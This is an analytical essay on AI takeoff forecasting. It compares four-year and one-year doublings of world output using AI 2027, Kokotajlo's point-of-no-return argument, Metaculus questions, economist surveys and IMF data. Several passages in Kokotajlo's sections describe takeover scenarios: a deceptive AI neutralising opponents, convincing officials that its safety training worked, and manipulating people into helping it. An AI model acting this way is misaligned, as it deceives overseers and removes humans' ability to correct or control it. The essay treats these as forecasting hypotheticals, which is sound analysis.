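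In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply to the bottleneck argument. They accept that regulation and human preferences could keep large parts of the economy from being automated, but point out that output could still grow enormously before those parts held it back. They think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work.

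The table of weak links supports their point about size. Suppose people keep 10% of tasks forever, and these tasks are perfect complements to the rest. If workers can move to them freely, output can still rise tenfold, which is more than three doublings. The total gain would stay below one doubling only if workers couldn't move and the tasks were very strong complements.

But a large gain can also come slowly. In the same example, with ordinary growth of 3% a year and AI taking over tasks at a steady pace, the outcome depends on how long AI takes to reach its limit of 90% of tasks.

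| Years for AI to take over 90% of tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than about 3.3 | A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it |
| About 3.3 to 9.5 | A four-year doubling, then a one-year doubling |
| About 9.5 to 46 | A four-year doubling but no one-year doubling |

Erdil and Besiroglu's reply therefore supports a four-year doubling much more strongly than a one-year doubling. If AI took 20 years to reach 90%, growth would peak at about 49% a year and then fall back to 3%. Christiano's main sentence would never apply, because output would never double within a year, although it would triple in the last four years of automation. This path would still count as a slow takeoff by his companion sentence, because output would double in the final two years after more than tripling in the eight years before that.

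## Scenarios in which superintelligence comes before the output growth

The growth models covered so far follow world output until it doubles within a year or stops accelerating. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk and at OpenAI, thinks the decisive events may happen before output accelerates at all. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that forecasters should date the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come when a company deploys a dangerous system, when the system finishes training, or years earlier. He expects people to lose influence gradually, so the point of no return would probably be a period rather than a day.

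Certain AI abilities would speed up the growth of world output, after a delay while firms adopted them. Certain abilities would also bring about the point of no return, after a delay of their own. The two events would coincide only if both sets of abilities arrived together and the delays were similar. Kokotajlo sees little reason to expect this, and thinks the point of no return will probably come before growth reaches even about 9% a year, a rate at which output doubles in eight years.

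He gives several reasons why it might come first:

- Winning in politics or war may take skills that are easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole economy.
- New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run could be worth the money to a political faction, but it couldn't replace ordinary workers.
- Takeovers can be quick. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, whereas speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms.
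- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves.
- AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to make AI safe.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI might not need to take over if it can neutralise the people who would oppose it, for example by convincing officials that the safety method used in its training had worked.

He also poses a dilemma for anyone who relies on output growth as a sign. If the important skills all arrive at the same time, AI soon goes from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and growth follows too late to be useful. If they arrive separately, the skills that raise output could come long before or long after the dangerous ones. But his first case includes a stage in which AI can do everything "badly and expensively". If that stage lasted several years, firms might use such systems to double output, as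 Christiano expects. The dilemma therefore counts against Christiano's test only if the stage is short.

Two of Kokotajlo's scenarios show how the test can mislead. In one, useful AI systems take years to spread through the economy. Everyone can see them improving, there are many small accidents to learn from, and several companies are competing. A deceptive AI then neutralises its opponents, and research accelerates so much that annual output growth jumps from 3% to 300% with no period near 30%. This scenario fails the test even though weaker systems came first and there was plenty of warning.

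In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Replacing one full-time worker for 2,000 hours a year would cost $20 million, so the AI hardly affects the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Costs and restrictions then hold growth back, and output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. This passes the test for intermediate doublings, even though people lose control before growth picks up.

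Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures give warning, whether AI systems are diverse, how worried people are, how many projects are near the front, and how strange the world has become. He expects them to correlate with the result of Christiano's test, but not very strongly. These conditions are closer to what people want to know, but much harder to measure.

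### Conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo's main historical comparison is with European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and he dates its clear acceleration to around 1850. He thinks people outside Europe had passed a point of no return by 1700. If Christiano is right that AI will resemble a faster Industrial Revolution, similar upheavals could come before growth noticeably accelerates.

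A commenter replied that European growth was already extraordinary by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the first rate was fast for the time. If the world's population had grown at 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000-fold, whereas the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold.

The commenter then gave a modern equivalent, in which American output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. A cautious observer would wait until the end of the second doubling to conclude that a new era had begun. Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better indicator than world output, because growth would probably accelerate there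 first.

These doublings mean growth of 4.7% and then 10.4% a year. That would be a striking acceleration, but output still would not have doubled in four years. If the commenter is right, people would have more warning than Kokotajlo suggests, but the point of no return could still come before Christiano's intermediate doubling.

Another commenter gave an economic reason for expecting growth to lag behind technology. Firms had to reorganise before they could make full use of steam engines, electric dynamos and computers. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt note that such technologies can even lower output at first, while people spend resources adapting to them. An AI revolution that started this way would look like a slowdown in the output figures.

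### What output figures can miss

World output might also fail to reflect a transformation that has already happened. Statisticians adjust output for inflation, which they measure by tracking the prices of what people buy. Suppose people spend half their income on goods that AI makes much cheaper, and half on goods whose prices don't change. If prices in the first half fall tenfold, a basket that cost $100 now costs $5 + $50, or $55. If they fall 10,000-fold, the basket costs just over $50.

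| Fall in price of the cheap half | Measured output with a fixed basket | Measured output if people still spend half their income on the cheap half |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 3.2 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.00 | 100 |

The second technology is a thousand times better than the first, but with a fixed basket it raises measured output by only another 10%, and neither technology quite doubles it. AI could therefore make half of everything almost free without producing either an intermediate doubling or a one-year doubling in measured output.

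In practice, statisticians update the basket as spending changes, so the result depends on what people do with the savings. If they buy so much more of the cheap goods that they still spend half their income on them, the larger price fall raises output 100-fold. If they soon have all they want of the cheap goods and spend the savings on the other goods, output stays close to the fixed-basket figure. This is the weak-link problem again, in terms of prices. The low figure isn't exactly wrong, since people still can't get much more of the scarce goods, but it would be a poor guide to how powerful the technology had become.

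World output figures might miss some activity. An AI that built its own machines, or manipulated people into helping it for free, might leave few payments to record. In a later discussion, a commenter suspected that a truly fast takeoff would make output figures obsolete before anyone had collected them. Kokotajlo thinks the share prices of AI companies would be a significantly better indicator than world output, though still not a great one. Investors can respond to expected profits years before a product affects the economy.

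### *AI 2027*, month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) turns this kind of argument into a dated scenario. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains its AI systems to be especially good at AI research. The table uses the scenario's multiplier for how much these systems speed up algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes ten months of normal algorithmic progress in one month. AI as a whole then improves about five times as fast as before, because about half of earlier progress came from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual pace.

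| Date | Most advanced AI at OpenBrain | Multiplier | Products and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a useful coding assistant | 1.5 | OpenBrain releases Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top research engineers | 3 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 too |
| June and July 2027 | Many more copies of Agent-3 | 10 | OpenBrain releases the weaker Agent-3-mini |
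| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any person at AI research | 50 | The public has no access to Agent-4 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5, a superintelligence | Not given | "GDP is ballooning" |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5, much improved | Not given | The public can use Agent-5, and growth is "stratospheric" |
| End of 2028 | Agent-5 | Not given | Factories make a million new robots a month |

In *AI 2027*, AI can do all of OpenBrain's coding by March 2027 and all of its research by August. Superintelligence arrives in December, before nearly all the economic growth. Each system helps to build a slightly better one, so there is no single leap, but the whole sequence takes much less than four years. The narrator later describes that December as probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

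Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't give yearly figures for world output, but they say that growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 32-fold, over a few years. That would raise growth from 3% a year to about 95%, which nearly doubles output in a year. Whether the scenario passes Christiano's test depends on when growth reaches that rate. If output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2027, passing the test requires the following growth.

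| First one-year doubling begins | Average annual growth needed from January 2028 until then |
|---|---|
| January 2029 | 83% |
| July 2029 | 51% |
| January 2030 | 37% |
| January 2031 | 25% |

In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligent AI is directing special economic zones full of robot factories by the end of 2028. This robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. *Introducing AI 2027* has most of the economy automated by about 2029. If one-year doublings of world output began in January 2029, output would have had to grow by 83% in 2028 to complete an intermediate doubling first. The public could not use Agent-5 until around the middle of 2028, so the scenario would almost certainly skip the intermediate doubling.

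A start in January 2030 would give the path a reasonable chance of passing. If growth climbs steadily from January 2028, the 21-month climb calculated earlier puts the dividing line between passing and failing in autumn 2029. The scenario therefore probably fails the test, but only by months. It fails the companion test more clearly. Output rises by only about 27% in the eight years to the end of 2027, so if it then doubles over 2028 and 2029, no eight-year doubling comes before the two-year one.

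In the second ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds safer systems, but the timing hardly changes. By February 2028, the company has an AI that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task and speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 200. The AI thinks that aggressive deployment could advance civilisation by decades within a year or two. That would again leave little time for a four-year doubling of world output.

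The dates in AI 2027 are less firm than its month-by-month story makes them look. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, that year of progress would take five years, which could give firms time to double world output with the systems that came before superintelligence, even if the order of events stayed the same.

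### A takeoff model without world output

In December 2025, the group behind *AI 2027* published a new model of how AI could automate its own development. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) times five milestones:

- An *automated coder* can replace an AI company's whole coding staff.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the rest of the research as well, and is as good as the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments.
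- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is further ahead of the company's best researcher than that researcher is ahead of the median one, by a factor of two.
- A *top-human-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An *artificial superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

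All five describe what AI can do, and the first three concern only AI research. World output isn't among the model's results. The model combines tasks using the same kind of formula that Davidson applies to the economy, but only to calculate how much coding an AI company gets done when AI does part of it.

The model estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It adjusts for changes in computing power and for AI's help with research. After that point, better coding matters less and less, because the company lacks the computing power to run all the experiments it can write. Progress then depends mostly on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. If AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of capability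 takes less time than the last. Otherwise the acceleration fades until more computing power is available. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months in some simulations and much longer in others.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, adjusted its results using his own judgement. He raised the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year from 26% to 30%, and in under three years from 43% to 60%. He did this partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which he thinks could speed up AI substantially within a year. His forecast doesn't include an estimate of how fast output would grow.

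The AI Futures Project's review of other forecasting methods includes one that extrapolates the combined revenue of the leading AI companies. That revenue was about $20 billion at the time and growing roughly 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of world output, around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

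Growth of 4.1-fold a year exceeds the tripling threshold, so this extrapolation would also fail Christiano's test if AI output simply added to human output. The one calculation in the review that reaches the scale of the world economy therefore points to a fast takeoff.

The group's new model puts the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous model did. Lifland's own median became mid-2032. Even if the later stages are just as quick, the delay gives weaker systems more time to raise output before the final acceleration begins, so a four-year doubling could start well before anyone builds an automated coder.

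### Fast research and slow deployment

*My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as limited computing power, from those that slow the automation of the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both are serious, the feedback cycle is long. *AI 2027* has the conditions for a fast takeoff because the bottlenecks on AI progress turn out to be much weaker than those on automation. A few companies can run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers in data centres they already have, while everyone else still has to change how they work.

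Suppose, for example, that an AI appears that would double world output if everyone used it, but firms take four years to adopt it, with output rising by the same amount each year. Suppose also that a superintelligence needs one year of preparation before it can start a one-year doubling.

If the superintelligence arrives four years after the first system, output has doubled over four years by the time the one-year doubling begins, so the path passes. If it arrives after only one year, the one-year doubling begins when firms are halfway through adopting the first system. Output has by then risen by half, or by about 70% over four years with ordinary growth of 3%, so the path fails. Capability can rise smoothly in both cases, but in the second it reaches superintelligence three years sooner.

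Someone who expects steady progress can therefore still forecast a fast takeoff, if superintelligence is close. Yudkowsky's 2021 argument that regulation would keep weaker AI out of the economy, which Kokotajlo later added to his own list of possibilities, can lead to the same forecast. Both arguments depend on superintelligence arriving before weaker systems have had time to change output.

### Would weaker systems have to pay for the stronger ones?

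In a discussion with Kokotajlo, Christiano disagreed that deployment must be slow and still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before they had a substantially better one. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but didn't change his position significantly.

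Companies also have a financial reason to deploy weaker systems. Training and running AI is expensive, and a company that keeps its best systems to itself gives up the revenue they would earn. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, so it depends heavily on sales. It is also under pressure from competitors, who are only three to nine months behind. In July 2027, it responds to their new products by releasing Agent-3-mini, four months after developing Agent-3.

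Under the financial argument, companies will probably sell weaker systems widely, but the sums are too small to guarantee an intermediate doubling. A company that funded $1 trillion a year of computing entirely from sales would need revenue of less than 1% of today's world output. Even if its customers produced $3 of extra output for every dollar they paid, world output would be only about 2.5% higher.

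The case for economic growth coming first is much stronger if superintelligence needs spending of about $25 trillion a year, the scale chosen by the planner in Epoch AI's model. No group of investors could easily provide that from today's economy, so weaker AI would probably have to enlarge the economy first. *AI 2027* avoids this requirement because most of its late progress comes from better algorithms, discovered by AI researchers running on computers that OpenBrain already has. If those researchers instead needed ever larger data centres to test their ideas, they would have to wait for chips, power stations and enough revenue from customers to pay for them.

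## Stated probabilities and the growth figures they can be checked against

Christiano, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky have each indicated how likely they think world output is to skip the four-year doubling. The third and last rows below are second-hand.

| Whose view | Date | Wording | Chance of failing Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2018, repeated in 2021 | "like 30% on fast takeoff" | 30% |
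| Kokotajlo | 2021 | "more like 85% fast takeoff" | 85% |
| Christiano, according to Alexander | 2022 | "about a 1/3 chance of a fast takeoff" | 33% |
| Christiano | A later reply | "more like a 40-50% chance" | 40–50% |
| Yudkowsky, according to Bensinger | 2021 | A four-year doubling first is "far less than 30% likely" | No figure |

Christiano gave his later figure of 40–50% in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. He put almost all of it in worlds close to the boundary, where output might grow by 90% in the crucial four years instead of 100%, which is still about 17% a year. He gave less than 10% to much more abrupt scenarios and said that this number had kept falling. In 2021 he had given 10–20% to the kind of world Yudkowsky imagines. So he came to think that a failed test was more likely, but that a sudden jump from ordinary growth was probably less likely.

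His 30% also didn't mean he was 70% confident of a slow takeoff, because he gave probabilities similar to that 10–20% to other strange outcomes. These included no explosion in growth at all, and a single power that stops growth before output ever doubles in four years. Neither of these includes a one-year doubling, so the test has no result.

Christiano first said he had set the threshold to be more abrupt than any plausible historical precedent. Another participant pointed out the two early failures that AI Impacts had found. Christiano accepted that he was wrong, and said a failed test would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He still expects later research to show that those early accelerations were less abrupt.

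In one comment thread, Kokotajlo put the probability of a fast takeoff at 70% on his own, intuitive definition and at 85% on the output definition, citing Bensinger's list of conditions for the higher figure. The extra 15 points are for worlds where output skips the four-year doubling but takeoff isn't fast by his own definition.

Yudkowsky gave no percentage, but in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) he called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling of world output would come first, provided that an AI converting the solar system counts as output. One participant guessed that Yudkowsky would put 5% on a slow takeoff, 80% on a fast one and 15% on something else.

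### What forecasters on Metaculus expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, has asked about the test since March 2018. Its question, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval*, uses Christiano's sentence almost word for word and resolves in 2050. In October 2025, the combined forecast from 222 people was a 57% chance of yes.

That doesn't make the chance of a fast takeoff 43%, because the answer, read literally, is also no if no four-year doubling of output has happened by 2050. But this reading conflicts with another forecast on the site. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether any such doubling would happen before 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. The forecasts conflict because a slow takeoff by 2050 can't be more likely than a four-year doubling by 2050.

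The two forecasts are consistent if people answering the first question ignored worlds where output never doubles that quickly. Any one-year doubling falls within a four-year period in which output at least doubles, so the 43% covers both fast and slow takeoffs. Multiplying it by the 57% from the first question gives a 25% chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, leaving an 18% chance of a fast one and a 57% chance of neither. But different people answered the two questions, and the two groups may disagree.

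Neither forecast deserves much weight. Only one new forecaster joined the first question between April and October 2025, so many of its predictions may be old. Its wording also leaves "before" ambiguous, and under the looser reading nearly every growth path meets the condition.

The ambiguity is worse in Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). Its wording fits the loose reading, in which the eight-year doubling only has to finish before the two-year doubling does. On that reading, the answer is almost certainly yes if a two-year doubling ever happens, yet the forecast was only 61%.

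In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters gave a 58% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI is developed. Doubling output in four years takes growth of only 18.9% a year, but a single year of 30% growth isn't enough. If output grew by 3% in each of the other three years, it would rise by only 42% in total.

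A related forecast on the site puts the first year of 25% growth about 3.4 years after AGI, with a range from 1.6 years before it to 13.7 years after. If the middle estimate is right, AI weaker than AGI won't produce the four-year doubling. Growth could still pass the test if it climbed slowly enough after AGI.

### What economists expect from rapid AI progress

Economists' forecasts are much lower. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. It asked about US growth, both in general and assuming rapid AI progress by 2030.

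In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and can work through robots in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today, although firms may not have adopted it yet. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

| Group | Median growth in 2045–49, no scenario assumed | Median in 2025–29, rapid scenario | Median in 2045–49, rapid scenario | Median 90th percentile in 2045–49, rapid scenario |
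|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

None of these figures reaches 18.9% a year, the rate that doubles output in four years. The highest, 9.3%, is about half that and would double output in nearly eight years, while 5.3% would take over 13. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calculates that growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy grows by 100% in four years.

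The survey leaves more room for an intermediate doubling than the table suggests. It covered only 2025–29 and 2045–49, so its forecasts don't rule out a fast doubling in the 15 years between. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts to measure disagreement, although some experts had forecast growth well above that. The pooled figures therefore can't show how much probability people gave to a four-year doubling.

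Still, the typical respondent doesn't expect one, and doubts about AI's abilities are not the main reason. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. Economists explained their moderate general forecasts with slow adoption, ageing populations, infrastructure shortages and the gradual effects of earlier technologies. If the economists are right, there will be no one-year doubling either, so their forecasts count against Christiano's prediction without supporting Yudkowsky's.

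Some economic models come close to the threshold. Karger and colleagues cite one by Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year after AGI. At 18%, output would double in 4.2 years.

### Measured growth, and how much of it comes from AI

World output grew by 3.3% in 2024, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). Later figures are 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. Together, these give growth of 14% over the four years, compared with the 100% needed for an intermediate doubling.

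AI already affects growth figures, mostly through investment. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said investment in AI infrastructure was a key factor in keeping world growth near 3%, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026). In the United States, AI-related investment accounts for a large share of growth, and the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* leaves open whether this is a bubble or the start of a lasting rise in productivity.

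The difference matters for Christiano's test because a four-year doubling has to come mainly from what AI produces. A new data centre counts towards output in the year it is built, whether or not the AI inside turns out to be useful, but building adds to growth only if the amount built rises from year to year. Lifting world growth from 3.1% to 18.9% through investment alone would require annual spending to rise by about $18.6 trillion in one year, and by even more the next, without displacing other spending.

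Estimates of AI's effect on productivity are small. In January 2026 the IMF thought AI adoption could add up to 0.3 percentage points to that year's world growth, according to Republic World's *IMF Flags Resilient 2026 Outlook Despite Trade Headwinds, Bets on AI Boom*. The net loss from closing the Strait of Hormuz is about as large, as reported in Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). A broad stock market correction might reduce growth by more than AI adds, by 0.4 points, according to eWeek's *AI Is Quietly Propping Up the Global Economy, IMF Says*. World growth could therefore stay at 3% even if AI's contribution changed noticeably.

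Longer-run estimates vary more. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points. The OECD estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points for labour productivity in the countries most exposed to AI. Adding the highest of these estimates, 1.3 points, to today's growth would shorten the doubling time of world output only to about 16 years.

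These estimates don't rule out much faster growth later. Aghion and Bunel, for example, started from the tasks GPT-4, released in 2023, could do with the help of other software, and expect the gains to fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas. But the figures show that the acceleration Christiano expects has not begun.

### How the date changes the result

If the first one-year doubling begins in year T, the four-year doubling has to start by T − 4. Growth can speed up later than that, because fast growth in the second half of the four years can make up for slow growth in the first half. On the steady climb worked out at the beginning, growth needs to rise above its usual rate only 21 months before T. But the later T is, the more time weaker AI has to raise output before then.

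Suppose weaker AI raises the growth rate by a fifth every year, from 3.4% in 2027 to 4.1% in 2028, 4.9% in 2029 and so on, and superintelligence starts one-year doublings of world output in January of year T. Nobody has forecast this exact path, but it shows the effect of changing only T.

| T | Four-year window starts | Growth factor over the window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | January 2026 | 1.16 | Fails |
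| 2035 | January 2031 | 1.43 | Fails |
| 2045 | January 2041 | 6.3 | Passes |

AI's effect on the economy follows the same gradual course in every row until superintelligence arrives, so the result depends only on whether it arrives before or after a cutoff near the end of 2038.

The window for 2030 has already opened, and output has grown by about 3% in its first year. If the IMF is also right about 2027, output would have to grow by 37% in each of 2028 and 2029 to double over the window. Even if the growth rate rose by half each year instead of a fifth, output would increase by only 21% over the window. A one-year doubling that begins in January 2030 would therefore almost certainly mean a fast takeoff.

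The result for 2035 depends on how quickly weaker AI speeds up growth. If the growth rate rises by half each year, output more than triples in the four years before 2035, and the path passes easily. Growth could also stay ordinary until the end of 2030, and the path would still pass if growth then averaged 18.9% for four years. For 2045, growth could stay ordinary until the end of 2040 if it then averaged the same rate for four years.

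Another participant in the debate recalled Christiano saying that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years. The same person worked out that in a slow takeoff with AGI in 2030, world output would double over 2025–28 and again in 2029. Given the growth recorded and forecast for 2025–27, output would have to rise by 81% in 2028 to complete the first doubling.

A later takeoff doesn't guarantee an intermediate doubling, because weaker AI must still be useful enough, for long enough, to produce one. Christiano thinks the gap between AI that produces growth of about 50% a year and AI that produces 100% will probably last years, not months or decades. After ordinary growth of 3% a year, about 18 months at 50% would complete a four-year doubling. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay on trend until the end, so in his view a delay until 2045 wouldn't make an intermediate doubling more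 likely.

People who agree about how AI affects growth can therefore give very different odds of a fast takeoff because they expect the effect at different times. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of a fast takeoff at 90% if one-year doublings begin before 2035, and at 25% if they begin later. If one gives the earlier start a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%, their overall odds of a fast takeoff should be about 32% and 58%. Metaculus forecasters put the arrival of transformative AI in 2042, but their range of 2031 to 2069 includes both failing and passing dates on the path in the table.
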